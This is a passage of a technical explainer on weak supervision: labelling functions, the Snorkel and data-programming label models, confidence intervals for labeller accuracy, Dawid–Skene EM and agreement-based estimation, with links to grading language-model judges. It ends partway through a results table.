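# Weak supervision with labelling functions: learning how accurate noisy labellers are, and what this means for automated judges

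## What is a labelling function, and why does its accuracy have to be learned?

Weak supervision is a family of machine-learning methods for building training data without asking people to label every item. A classifier normally learns from examples that people have already labelled with the right answer, such as messages marked as spam or X-rays marked as normal. In weak supervision, users instead write short programs called labelling functions, each of which guesses the label of some items and gives no answer on the rest. Each guess takes almost no effort to produce, but many of them are wrong. A statistical model then estimates how much to trust each program and combines the guesses into training labels.

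People write labelling functions because labelling by hand is expensive. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *Snorkel*, a paper on the weak supervision software of the same name, write that deep learning needs tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples for peak performance. Only trained specialists can label medical images or scientific papers, and when teams change their categories halfway through a project, the specialists have to start again. A rule is easier to revise because the specialist can edit it and rerun it over the whole collection.

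### Three rules for one task

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, the paper that introduced the best-known form of weak supervision, use an example from genetics. A program collects sentences from the scientific literature that mention both a gene and a disease. For each pair, a classifier has to decide whether the sentence says that the gene causes the disease (+1) or not (−1). The user writes three labelling functions:

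1. A database lookup. If a database of known relations lists the pair, the rule votes +1. Otherwise it abstains, which the code records as 0.
2. A text heuristic. If the words between the gene and the disease include "not cause", the rule votes −1. Otherwise it abstains.
3. A hybrid. If the word "associated" stands between the two names and a second database lists the pair, the rule votes +1. Otherwise it abstains.

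Abstaining lets the user write down only what they know. A pair's absence from a database is poor evidence that the gene is harmless, so the lookup abstains when a pair is missing. Ratner and colleagues expect the lookup to label few pairs with relatively high accuracy, and the text heuristic to label many more with lower accuracy.

Almost anything that returns a label or abstains can be a labelling function. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) lists keyword rules, knowledge bases, classifiers trained for related tasks, off-the-shelf language tools and individual crowd workers. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) describes prompts that make a code-writing language model produce labelling functions. This saves specialists time, but nobody knows in advance how accurate the resulting functions are.

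### What the votes look like

Running every labeller on every item gives the label matrix, which has one row per item and one column per labeller. Below is an invented example for the three rules above, with two columns added on the right. The last column holds the human label, which a person gives and which counts as the truth when measuring accuracy. In ordinary weak supervision, this column is empty for nearly all items.

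| Sentence | Lookup | "Not cause" | Hybrid | Majority vote | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gene A causes disease B. | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Gene C does not cause disease D. | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3. Gene E does not cause disease X but does cause disease F. (The pair is E and F.) | +1 | −1 | 0 | tie | +1 |
| 4. Gene G is associated with, but does not cause, disease H. | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
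| 5. Mutations in gene I lead to disease J. | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | +1 |

A rule's coverage is the share of items it votes on. The lookup and the text heuristic each cover 60%, and the hybrid covers 20%. Some papers, including *Data Programming*, also use "coverage" for the share of items that get at least one vote. Joint coverage is a clearer name for that, and here it is 80%. Overlap is the share of items with two or more votes, and conflict is the share with opposing votes. Both are 40% in this table, because only sentences 3 and 4 have more than one vote and the rules disagree on both.

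The accuracy of a rule, written p, is the share of its votes that are right, not counting abstentions. For votes of +1 and −1, the formulas are simpler with a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a rule that is always right, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for a rule that is always wrong. The lookup and the text heuristic each have two right votes out of three, so p = 2/3 and a = 1/3. The hybrid has voted once and got it wrong, which would make a = −1, but one vote is too little evidence to trust that figure.

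Sentence 4 is where counting votes fails. Two rules vote +1 and one votes −1, so the majority is for a causal claim that the sentence explicitly rejects. Both databases list the pair, perhaps because some other study found a link, but the task is to label this sentence. Whether the majority deserves to win depends on numbers that do not appear in the row. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that, once the true label is known, one rule's error says nothing about another's. (The second assumption is called conditional independence.) If each rule is right in 80% of its votes, the odds in favour of +1 are

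(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4 to 1,

or a probability of 80%. If the two database rules are right only 60% of the time and the text heuristic 90%, the odds become

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 1 to 4,

and the probability of +1 drops to 20%. The votes are the same in both cases and the label flips. The tie on sentence 3 has the same cure: any difference in accuracy between the two rules breaks it. And conditional independence is itself doubtful here, since one database may have copied entries from the other, in which case the two +1 votes are worth little more than one.

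The calculation also used the class balance, which is the share of items that truly belong to each class. Equal classes simplify the arithmetic but are uncommon in practice. Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel on five two-class tasks, where the share of positive items ranged from 4.1%, for chemical reactions in scientific abstracts, to 36.8%, for mentions of pain in health records. Some methods need the user to supply the class balance.

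Real label matrices are much emptier than the invented one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) measured the rules in *WRENCH*, a benchmark of 22 datasets with their labelling functions, against human labels where these existed. For a task on links between chemicals and diseases, each of the 33 rules voted on an average of 6.27% of the examples, and together they covered 90.72%. Their average accuracy was 75.27%. These averages vary widely between tasks. On spam text messages, 73 rules each voted on an average of only 0.72% of messages, but their average accuracy was 97.26%. Four rules for basketball video frames each voted on about half the frames, with an average accuracy of 62.04%, not far above a coin flip. Assuming that rules of thumb are about 80% accurate would be badly wrong for both the spam and basketball tasks.

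Conflicts between rules are even rarer. In the genomics application in *Data Programming*, Ratner and colleagues used 146 rules. At least one rule voted on 53.61% of the items, more than one on 26.71%, and the votes conflicted on 2.05%. Only the items with more than one vote can be used to learn accuracy by comparing rules with each other.

### From rules to a trained classifier

The usual pipeline has five steps. Users write the labelling functions, often after looking through a small sample of the data. The software applies them to a large unlabelled collection and records their votes in the label matrix. A statistical model called the label model estimates how accurate each function is and, in many versions, which functions tend to make errors together. It then turns each row of votes into a probability for each label. Finally, an ordinary classifier, called the end model, trains on those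 probabilities. Some later methods train both models at once.

It is tempting to round the probabilities off and hand the end model plain labels. Ratner and colleagues give a case against this in the Snorkel paper. One source is accurate but votes rarely; another votes often and is weak. Taking the first source's label wherever it exists, and the second's everywhere else, gives a training set that is 60.3% accurate, which is only marginally better than the weak source alone. The end model has no way to tell the good labels from the bad ones. With probabilities it does. If the label model puts an item at 80% positive, the training procedure charges the end model

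0.8 × (loss if the label is +1) + 0.2 × (loss if the label is −1),

so a confident label pulls hard on the classifier and an uncertain one hardly at all.

Training an end model is useful even though the label model already produces labels, because the end model can help with sentences on which no rule votes, such as sentence 5 in the table. For these, the label model has only the class balance to go on. The end model uses the whole sentence and can learn wording that tends to appear alongside the patterns in the rules. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the later paper, reports a real example: "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." All 33 rules abstained on whether magnesium caused the disease, but a neural network trained on the probabilistic labels correctly marked the sentence as positive.

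The end model can use a different kind of data from the rules. In one Snorkel experiment, the team wrote rules that applied to radiologists' text reports, then used the resulting labels to train a classifier on the X-ray images. The classifier can label an X-ray that has no report, which the rules cannot do.

### Where the idea came from

The problem of grading labellers without an answer key predates large-scale machine learning. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate error rates in patient records when the patients' true responses are not available. Crowdsourcing later made the problem common. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label text. The workers' labels agreed closely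 with existing expert labels on all five tasks.

A second line of work used databases instead of workers. The usual reference for this approach is *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009). According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, it rests on the hypothesis that any sentence containing two related entities is likely to express their relation. Sentence 4 shows how that goes wrong. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) notes that early distant supervision used a single heuristic and assumed that its labels contained no noise.

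Using several heuristics requires a way to settle their disagreements. Before data programming, Ratner's team and its collaborators arranged the rules by hand in a fixed order and used the label from the first rule that voted. Getting the order right often took a domain expert weeks or more. In 2016, data programming replaced the ordering with estimates of each rule's accuracy, and Snorkel later implemented the method as open-source software. By 2019, Snorkel's users included Google, Intel and Stanford Hospital.

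The Snorkel paper still uses crowd workers, in two roles. In a task on the sentiment of tweets about the weather, it treats each of 102 workers as a labelling function with unknown accuracy. In a task on identifying spouses in news articles, the majority vote of three workers per item supplies the human labels for testing. A label therefore counts as a "human label" because someone decided to treat it as true, and it can still be wrong even though people produced it.

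### Three routes to accuracy

There are three ways to find out how accurate a labelling function is.

The simplest way to estimate a labelling function's accuracy is to check its votes against human labels. Snorkel has a function that does this, normally on a small hand-labelled development set. This measures accuracy directly, but somebody has to pay for the labels, and a rule with 1% coverage will vote on only about five items in a sample of 500.

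A rule's accuracy can also be estimated from its agreement with other rules alone. If two rules seldom make the same mistake, they are usually both right when they agree, so the pattern of agreement across many rules carries information about the accuracy of each one. This method uses unlabelled data, which is usually plentiful, but it depends on assumptions about how the rules' errors are related. When those assumptions do not match the data, which is called misspecification, the estimates can be wrong without any sign of it in the votes.

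The remaining option is to combine a small human-labelled set with the votes on a large unlabelled one. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists several systems that also take labelled items as input, including ASTRA and SPEAR. The WRENCH benchmark excluded such methods, so its comparisons don't show whether a few human labels would have done better.

Data programming in its original form estimates the accuracy of labelling functions from their agreement, without human labels. It looks for the accuracies that make the observed label matrix most probable. But Ratner and colleagues still assume that Snorkel's users have a small labelled development set, which helps them choose the model's settings, and a separate labelled test set. For the chemical–disease task, the development set held 888 items and the test set 4,620, compared with 8,272 unlabelled items for training. The health records task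 had far more unlabelled data relative to labelled data, with 913 development items, 604 test items and 225,607 unlabelled training items.

Developers began to use language models to grade the output of other models because human grading, like human labelling, is slow and expensive. A language model acting as a judge is another labeller of unknown accuracy, so a developer who wants to rely on its verdicts faces the same question of how to grade a labeller and has the same three options.

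## What can a small human-labelled set reveal about a labeller?

Comparing a labeller's votes with human labels gives the counts for a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true label and one column for each label the labeller gives. The matrix below is an invented example for a rule that votes on all 100 items in a sample, 20 of which are truly positive.

| Human label | Rule votes +1 | Rule votes −1 | Total |
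|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| −1 | 12 | 68 | 80 |

The rule is right on 12 + 68 items, so p = 80%. But a program that voted −1 on everything would also score 80% here without ever finding a positive. The matrix distinguishes the two by showing that this rule gives the right label to 60% of the truly positive items and 85% of the truly negative ones. For a judge that passes or fails outputs, these shares are called sensitivity and specificity, and developers can use them to correct the judge's overall score. The columns show that a +1 vote from this rule is right only half the time, and a −1 vote 89% of the time.

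### How wide are the error bars?

Another 100 items would have given a slightly different count. If the items are a random sample, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where n is the number of labelled items on which the rule voted. Score each vote 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single score. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the square root turns it back into the units of p. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way.

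For a rule that is right 80% of the time on 100 items, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the interval is about 8 points either way. If the rule votes on only 10 of the 100, the interval grows to about 25 points either way. Halving an interval takes four times as many labels.

The interval for 10 votes runs from 55% to 105%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve, and ten draws are too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines this problem for language-model benchmarks, where a right answer corresponds to a right vote. In simulated tests of 100 questions, with each model's true accuracy known, intervals that should have contained that accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the votes are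 all right or all wrong, because the standard error is then zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is Bayesian: treat all accuracies as equally likely at first, and after k right votes out of n, read the interval off a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The other is the Wilson interval,

[ p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96,

which pulls the estimate towards 50% when n is small and never leaves the range from 0 to 100%.

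| Right votes | Simple formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 79% |

A labeller that gets eight out of ten right may therefore be no more accurate than a coin flip. The last row is the hybrid rule from the genetics example, and its single wrong vote is compatible with almost any accuracy.

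Both formulas assume the items are independent. Ten sentences from one scientific paper provide less information about a rule than ten sentences from ten papers, because the same turn of phrase may cause the same error each time. A standard correction accounts for such clusters, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues its intervals also missed their target coverage when samples were small.

### Low coverage and rare classes

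The n in the formula counts votes, so a rule that seldom votes needs many labelled items. In the WRENCH benchmark, the average rule for the chemical–disease task votes on 6.27% of items, so getting 100 votes from it takes about 1,600 randomly chosen labelled items. The average rule for spam text messages votes on 0.72%, so 100 votes would take almost 14,000 labelled messages, more than twice the number in that dataset.

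For a single rule, labelling only the items on which it votes cuts the number of labels needed from 1,600 to 100. Most of this reduction disappears with all 33 chemical–disease rules, because 100 labelled votes per rule makes 3,300 in total, and an item with any votes has only two or three.

Rare classes cause the same shortage. If 4.1% of items are positive, as in Snorkel's chemical reactions task, labelling 500 random items yields about 20 positives. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 20 items has an interval of roughly 18 points either way. People can choose which items to label by how the rule voted, but not by their true class, which is unknown until they are labelled.

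This is stratified sampling: divide the items into groups, label a chosen number from each, then weight the results by the groups' real sizes. Suppose a rule votes +1 on 400 items and −1 on 9,600. A random sample of 100 would contain about four of the +1 votes. Instead, someone labels 50 items from each group and finds that 40 of the +1 votes and 49 of the −1 votes are right. The overall accuracy is

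0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 98% = 97.3%.

Without the weights, the estimate of overall accuracy would be 89%, which is wrong because the sample has far too many +1 votes. The stratified sample estimates the accuracy of the +1 votes to within about 11 points, compared with 39 for the random sample, but its interval for overall accuracy is slightly wider, at 3.8 points instead of 3.2.

Sensitivity remains hard to measure even then. By these figures, the rule finds 320 positives and misses 192, so its sensitivity is 62.5%. But the 192 is estimated from one wrong vote among 50, and a second wrong vote would have doubled it.

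### From accuracies to weights

Once the accuracies are known, Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine the votes. It is the same multiplication of odds as in the genetics example. The odds that an item is positive, given the votes, are

P(+1) / P(−1) × P(votes | +1) / P(votes | −1).

Conditional independence splits the second fraction into one factor per labeller. If a labeller is right with probability p whichever class the item belongs to, its +1 vote contributes p/(1 − p) and its −1 vote contributes (1 − p)/p. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

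log odds = log[P(+1) / P(−1)] + Σ vⱼ log[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)],

where vⱼ is labeller j's vote of +1, −1 or 0. An abstention adds nothing, provided that abstaining is equally likely in both classes. So each labeller's weight is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of its being right. A coin flip gets a weight of zero. A rule that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which reverses its votes.

The rule in the confusion matrix above is more accurate on one class than on the other, so its two votes need different weights. Its +1 vote adds log(0.60/0.15) = 1.39, and its −1 vote subtracts only 0.75.

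For labellers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker labellers' weights add up to 2.23, so they almost cancel the strongest labeller's vote when both disagree with it. If the classes are equally common, the weaker pair's label is then 50.9% likely to be correct. Always choosing the label with the larger total weight is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than using the strongest labeller alone. The benefit is knowing which labels to trust, since a label that all three agree on is 98.8% likely to be correct.

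Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this weighting to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors when the labellers are independent, the classes are equally common and the accuracies are known. In practice, people know only that a labeller got k of m items right, and then no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies.

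The weights are much less certain than the accuracies suggest. The standard error of a log-odds weight is about 1/√(mp(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 100%. With 100 labelled votes each, the three weights and their 95% intervals are 2.20 ± 0.65, 1.39 ± 0.49 and 0.85 ± 0.43. These intervals are far too wide to tell whether the other two labellers should outvote the strongest. About 170 labelled votes would narrow the strongest labeller's interval to ± 0.5. Berend and Kontorovich's conservative bound requires about 4,900 votes from the strongest labeller to guarantee, with 95% probability, that all three weights are that close.

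A perfect score on a short test gives a labeller infinite weight. Ten right out of ten gives log(1/0), so that labeller overrules all the others combined. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight for small samples, k/m − ½ for k right out of m, which is always finite and is proportional to the estimate of a = 2p − 1. However, with this weight one excellent labeller can no longer outvote many mediocre ones, even when it should. They also analyse a Bayesian version. If all accuracies are assumed equally likely at first, the weight becomes log[(k + 1)/(m − k + 1)], which is 2.40 for ten out of ten.

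### Why rules look better on the labels that shaped them

With many rules and few labels, the weights will overfit the labelled sample, because some rules will look accurate by luck. Suppose 100 rules vote by coin flip, and ten of each rule's votes can be checked against human labels. About five of the rules will get at least eight right and receive a weight of 1.39 or more, so their random votes will count heavily across the whole unlabelled collection.

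Fitting all the weights together, for instance with logistic regression, can account for rules that duplicate each other, but it also makes the weights more likely to fit chance patterns in the labels. Once there are as many weights as labelled items, the fit can usually reproduce every human label, even if the rules are no better than guessing. Shrinking the weights towards a common value reduces this overfitting, and making them all equal gives a majority vote. Weaver, a system that learns weights for AI judges, also loses accuracy when it has few labels.

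Another bias arises before anyone estimates a weight, because a rule tends to work best on items like the ones its author looked at while writing it. In *Nemo*, Hsieh, Zhang and Ratner (2022) give the example of someone who reads film reviews and writes the rule "funny means positive". In a food review, "funny" may well be a complaint. They checked this with 100 rules on Amazon product reviews, sorting the reviews into four groups by distance from the example that prompted each rule. On average, the rules had higher coverage and accuracy on reviews close to that example.

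Measuring a rule on the set that inspired it therefore overstates its accuracy. Suppose a rule votes on five items in the development set, one of which is the example its author had in mind, and is right 60% of the time elsewhere. Its vote on that example is right by construction, so its expected score is (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 68%, and higher still if the other four items are unusually similar to the example. The author may also have thrown away rules that did badly on the same set, which raises the scores of those that remain. Error bars don't account for any of these biases. A fair estimate needs labelled items that the author has not seen, and it stops being fair once the author revises rules to do better on those items.

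Hsieh and colleagues use the bias in their system, Nemo, which records the example that led to each rule and makes the rule abstain on items too far from it. This improved the end model's performance by an average of 11% across five text datasets and one image dataset. The rules in that comparison came from a simulated user that picked keywords with the help of the true labels, so the size of the gain for real users is less certain. Nemo also needs labelled validation items to choose how far from its original example each rule should apply.

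### Repairing and generating rules

A few human labels can help set a rule's weight, and they can also show where the rule goes wrong so that somebody can fix it. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) presents RuleCleaner, a system that automates this. One rule in the paper marks a product review as positive if it contains "star" or "stars", so it gets one-star reviews wrong. RuleCleaner changes the rule to vote negative if the review also contains "one".

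To repair the rules, an optimiser first finds the fewest votes to change on the labelled items so that every item has enough votes, enough of those votes are right, and every rule is accurate enough. The program then adds conditions to each rule, usually checks for a particular word, until the rule gives the required votes. It gives priority to words that best separate items needing different labels. Changing as few votes as possible is meant to limit overfitting, but the new conditions can still be crude. For example, the repaired star rule would also vote negative on "five stars, best one yet".

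With at most 150 labelled items, repair improved the accuracy of Snorkel's labels on eight of nine datasets. The true number of labels needed was higher, because half of the items in each sample were ones that Snorkel had got wrong, and someone has to find those errors first. If Snorkel is right 71% of the time, as it was on a fake-news task, finding 75 errors takes about 260 random labels.

Li and colleagues also repaired the rules for three other label models and for a plain majority vote:

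| Method for combining votes | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MeTaL | 53.8% | 69.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| FlyingSquid | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.5% | 69.0% |

Repairing the rules improved the label models a lot, but a majority vote over the original rules (bottom row) was already within a point of the best repaired result. Here, repair mostly helped label models that had handled the bad rules poorly.

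Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to repair the rules on two tasks. With 40 labelled articles, RuleCleaner raised accuracy on fake news from 71% to 92%, while GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 81%. With 20 labelled Amazon reviews, RuleCleaner raised accuracy from 60% to 77%, and GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 70%. GPT-4 Turbo mostly added synonyms, which kept each rule's meaning but did not address its exceptions. RuleCleaner's rules fit the labelled items perfectly, and they get longer as labels are added. When the labels doubled from 20 to 40, the average repaired rule grew by 70% to 79% on the three datasets measured. Li and colleagues take this slower growth as a sign that the rules do not overfit. That is weak evidence, and the accuracy on the full datasets is a better argument.

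Other systems generate rules from scratch. Snuba, which Varma and Ré introduced in 2018, fits many small classifiers, such as decision trees, to a labelled set and keeps the useful ones as labelling functions. *Adaptive Rule Discovery for Labeling Text Data* (2020) found that Snuba needed at least 200 randomly chosen labelled sentences for a task about directions and 1,000 for one about musicians. The musician sentences contained many different patterns, most of them rare, so a small sample held little evidence for each. When an expert picked the positive examples, 100 positives were enough. Snuba also did poorly at finding patterns that were scarce in its labelled set, such as those involving "composer" when the experimenters left out sentences with that word.

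A language model is trained on many more patterns than any labelled set contains, so it can suggest rules for which the set holds no evidence, and these are hard to check. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (Guan, Chen and Koudas, 2023) introduces DataSculpt, which shows a language model one unlabelled item at a time, along with a few labelled examples, and asks for keywords or text patterns that indicate the label. It discards any rule with an accuracy below 60% on a labelled validation set. This test is lenient for a rule that votes on only ten validation items, since a coin flip would pass 38% of the time. A rule that votes on none of the validation items passes automatically. The validation set for YouTube comments has 120 items, so a rule that votes on 1% of comments has a 30% chance of passing without any of its votes being checked.

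## How can accuracy be learned from agreement, without any human labels?

The label matrix shows how often any two labellers agree, without any human labels. Two labellers that are usually right will usually agree, while one that guesses at random agrees with everyone about half the time. With three or more labellers whose errors are unrelated, we can calculate each one's accuracy from the agreement rates.

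### The agreement identity

Suppose two labellers each vote +1 or −1 on every item, where v₁ and v₂ are their votes and Y is the true label. The product v₁v₂ is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average over many items, E[v₁v₂], is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. We can compute this average directly from the label matrix.

The product v₁Y is +1 when the first labeller is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is p₁ − (1 − p₁) = 2p₁ − 1, which is a₁. Nobody can compute this average without human labels, but the two kinds of product are related. Since Y² = 1,

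v₁v₂ = v₁v₂Y² = (v₁Y)(v₂Y).

If one labeller's being right says nothing about whether the other is right, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[v₁v₂] = a₁a₂.

A third labeller adds two more equations, E[v₁v₃] = a₁a₃ and E[v₂v₃] = a₂a₃. Multiplying the two equations that contain a₁ and dividing by the one that does not makes a₂ and a₃ cancel, leaving a₁². So

a₁ = √( E[v₁v₂] × E[v₁v₃] / E[v₂v₃] ).

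*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares this formula with the direct method, which uses human labels to estimate a₁ as the average of v₁Y. Unlike that average, the formula's estimate for one labeller depends on the outputs of two others.

The three labellers from the weighting example, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, have a = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If their errors are independent, they agree as follows:

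| Pair | E[vᵢvⱼ] | Share of items on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 74% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 66% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 62% |

We can recover the accuracies from the last column alone. An agreement rate of 74% means E[v₁v₂] = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, and the other two pairs give 0.32 and 0.24 in the same way. The formula then gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4.

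Agreement rates are measured on a finite sample, so the accuracies calculated from them are uncertain. With 1,000 unlabelled items, the standard error of the first labeller's accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.8. The error is much larger when the other labellers are weak. Two labellers that are each right 55% of the time agree on 50.5% of items, and a sample of 1,000 items gives that rate only to within about 3 points. The formula divides by a number that is zero at 50% agreement, so the estimated divisor could easily be zero.

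The derivation also assumes that each labeller is equally accurate on both classes. Suppose 80% of items are negative and three labellers vote −1 on everything. Each is 80% accurate, and they satisfy conditional independence because votes that never change carry no information about each other. But they agree on every item, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%. The error is smaller when accuracy differs less between the classes. For three independent copies of the rule in the earlier confusion matrix, which was right on 60% of positives and 85% of negatives, the formula would estimate an accuracy of 81.6% instead of 80%.

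### What agreement leaves open

Changing the sign of every a leaves all the products unchanged. Labellers that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time therefore agree with each other as often as labellers that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether a panel is usually right or usually wrong, and more unlabelled data does not help.

The label model needs an assumption to choose between the two solutions, usually that the labellers are better than chance on average. It doesn't need to assume that every labeller beats chance, because the signs of the products show which labellers are on the same side of chance. If labeller 3 disagrees with both of the others more than half the time, either it is worse than chance or they both are.

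The assumption can still lead to the wrong solution. Suppose the accuracies are 90%, 20% and 30%, perhaps because a trick fools two of the labellers but not the third. The average is below 50%, so the label model selects the mirror-image solution of 10%, 80% and 70%, and reverses the votes of the only good labeller.

Two labellers are not enough, even when both beat chance, because their agreement rate gives one equation with two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, 100% and 74%, or about 85% each. Adding a third labeller doesn't help if it guesses at random, because its value of a is zero. Both products that involve it are then zero, and the formula for the first labeller becomes 0/0.

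Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible set of parameters. If three labellers make independent errors and none has exactly chance accuracy, their accuracies are identifiable up to the overall sign, because swapping every labeller's accuracy with its error rate would fit the data equally well.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Real labellers are often better on one class than another, and many tasks have more than two classes. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model allows for both. According to the manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, their data were codings of what doctors said about patients' histories, and the same model works for diagnostic tests.

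Each labeller j gets its own error matrix, in which eⱼ(k | c) is the probability of answering k when the true class is c. There is also a share π(c) for each class. The true classes would make the error matrices easy to count, and the error matrices would make the true classes easy to estimate. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Give each item a starting probability for each class, such as the share of its votes that went to that class.
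2. Treat these probabilities as fractional human labels and re-estimate the error matrices. An item that is 70% likely to be positive counts as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative. Then eⱼ(k | c) is labeller j's fractional count of answers k on class c, divided by its total for class c. The new π(c) is the average probability of class c over all items.
3. Use the new error matrices to recompute each item's probabilities with Bayes' rule. The probability of class c is proportional to π(c) × e₁(v₁ | c) × e₂(v₂ | c) × …, with one factor for each vote.
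4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure", and the example of the three labellers above shows why. The table below uses a simplified version with one accuracy per labeller and equally common classes. This version starts from the majority's labels and assumes that the votes occur exactly as often as the true accuracies imply.

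| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: agreement with the majority | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After four rounds | 88.4% | 81.2% | 70.4% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Agreement with the majority overestimates the weakest labeller's accuracy by seven percentage points, because its own vote helps to decide the majority. EM removes most of that error in one round, then slowly approaches the true values. In practice, starting from the majority vote also leads EM to the solution with accuracies above 50%. If it started from the opposite labels, it would converge just as steadily on accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

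With two classes, three labellers are still the minimum. The full model has two unknowns per labeller (its sensitivity and specificity) and one for the class balance, making seven for three labellers. Three binary votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so seven of the frequencies are independent. With two labellers, there are five unknowns and only three independent frequencies.

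### The data programming likelihood

Crowdsourcing usually involves many workers who each label a few items. Data programming has a few functions that each vote on a large part of the collection. For independent functions, Ratner and colleagues treat their model as equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing one, with an extra parameter for abstaining. Function j votes with probability βⱼ, its coverage, and a vote is right with probability pⱼ. The classes are equally common. The probability of a row of votes together with a true label Y is then

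The joint probability of the true label Y and all the votes is ½ multiplied by one factor for each labelling function. The factor for function j is βⱼpⱼ if it votes Y, βⱼ(1 − pⱼ) if it votes −Y, and 1 − βⱼ if it abstains. Here βⱼ is the probability that function j votes, and pⱼ is the probability that it is correct when it does.

Since Y is unknown, the probability of a row's votes alone is the sum of this expression for Y = +1 and Y = −1. Fitting the label model means finding the coverages and accuracies that maximise the probability of the whole label matrix, or equivalently the sum of the log probabilities of its rows.

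If only function 1 votes on an item, its vote contributes ½β₁p₁ + ½β₁(1 − p₁) = ½β₁. The accuracy has dropped out, so the item carries no information about it. If functions 1 and 2 both vote +1, the contribution is

½β₁β₂ [ p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ],

and the bracket is the probability that the two agree. The likelihood therefore draws on the same evidence as the agreement identity, but it uses all the overlapping votes at once and gives each pattern its proper weight.

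This evidence may be scarce. In the pharmacogenomics task that Ratner and colleagues tested, only 0.35% of items had more than one vote, or about 5,900 out of 1.7 million. Votes conflicted on 0.32% of items, which is roughly nine in ten of those with more than one vote. Two independent functions that both beat chance should disagree less than half the time. The conflict rate was probably higher because many functions could vote for only one class. A function that can only vote "yes" can never agree with one that can only vote "no", however accurate both are, and the simple model doesn't account for such functions.

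Ratner and colleagues maximise the likelihood by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps. They then train the end model with the probability-weighted loss described earlier, which they call noise-aware. In full, it is:

average over items of { q log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − q) log(1 + e^(s)) } + ρ‖w‖².

Here q is the label model's probability that the item is positive, s is the end model's score for it, w holds the end model's weights, and ρ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. For a single item, the part in braces is smallest when s = log(q/(1 − q)), which makes the end model's probability equal to q.

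### What the 2016 experiments found

Ratner and colleagues tested data programming on three tasks that involved finding relations in text. The first used news articles from a 2014 competition. The second used the scientific literature to find links between genetic mutations and their effects, and the third was to find interactions between genes. The baseline was their earlier method, which applied the same labelling functions in a hand-tuned order and took the first vote.

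The results are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted relations that are real) and recall, or sensitivity (the share of real relations that the model finds), so it is low if either is low. Each task had one classifier with hand-designed features and one with features from an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in order.

| Task and features | First matching rule | Data programming | Gain |
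|---|---|---|---|
| News, hand-designed | 35.10 | 37.02 | 1.92 |
| News, LSTM | 32.66 | 35.78 | 3.12 |
| Genomics, hand-designed | 55.65 | 57.24 | 1.59 |
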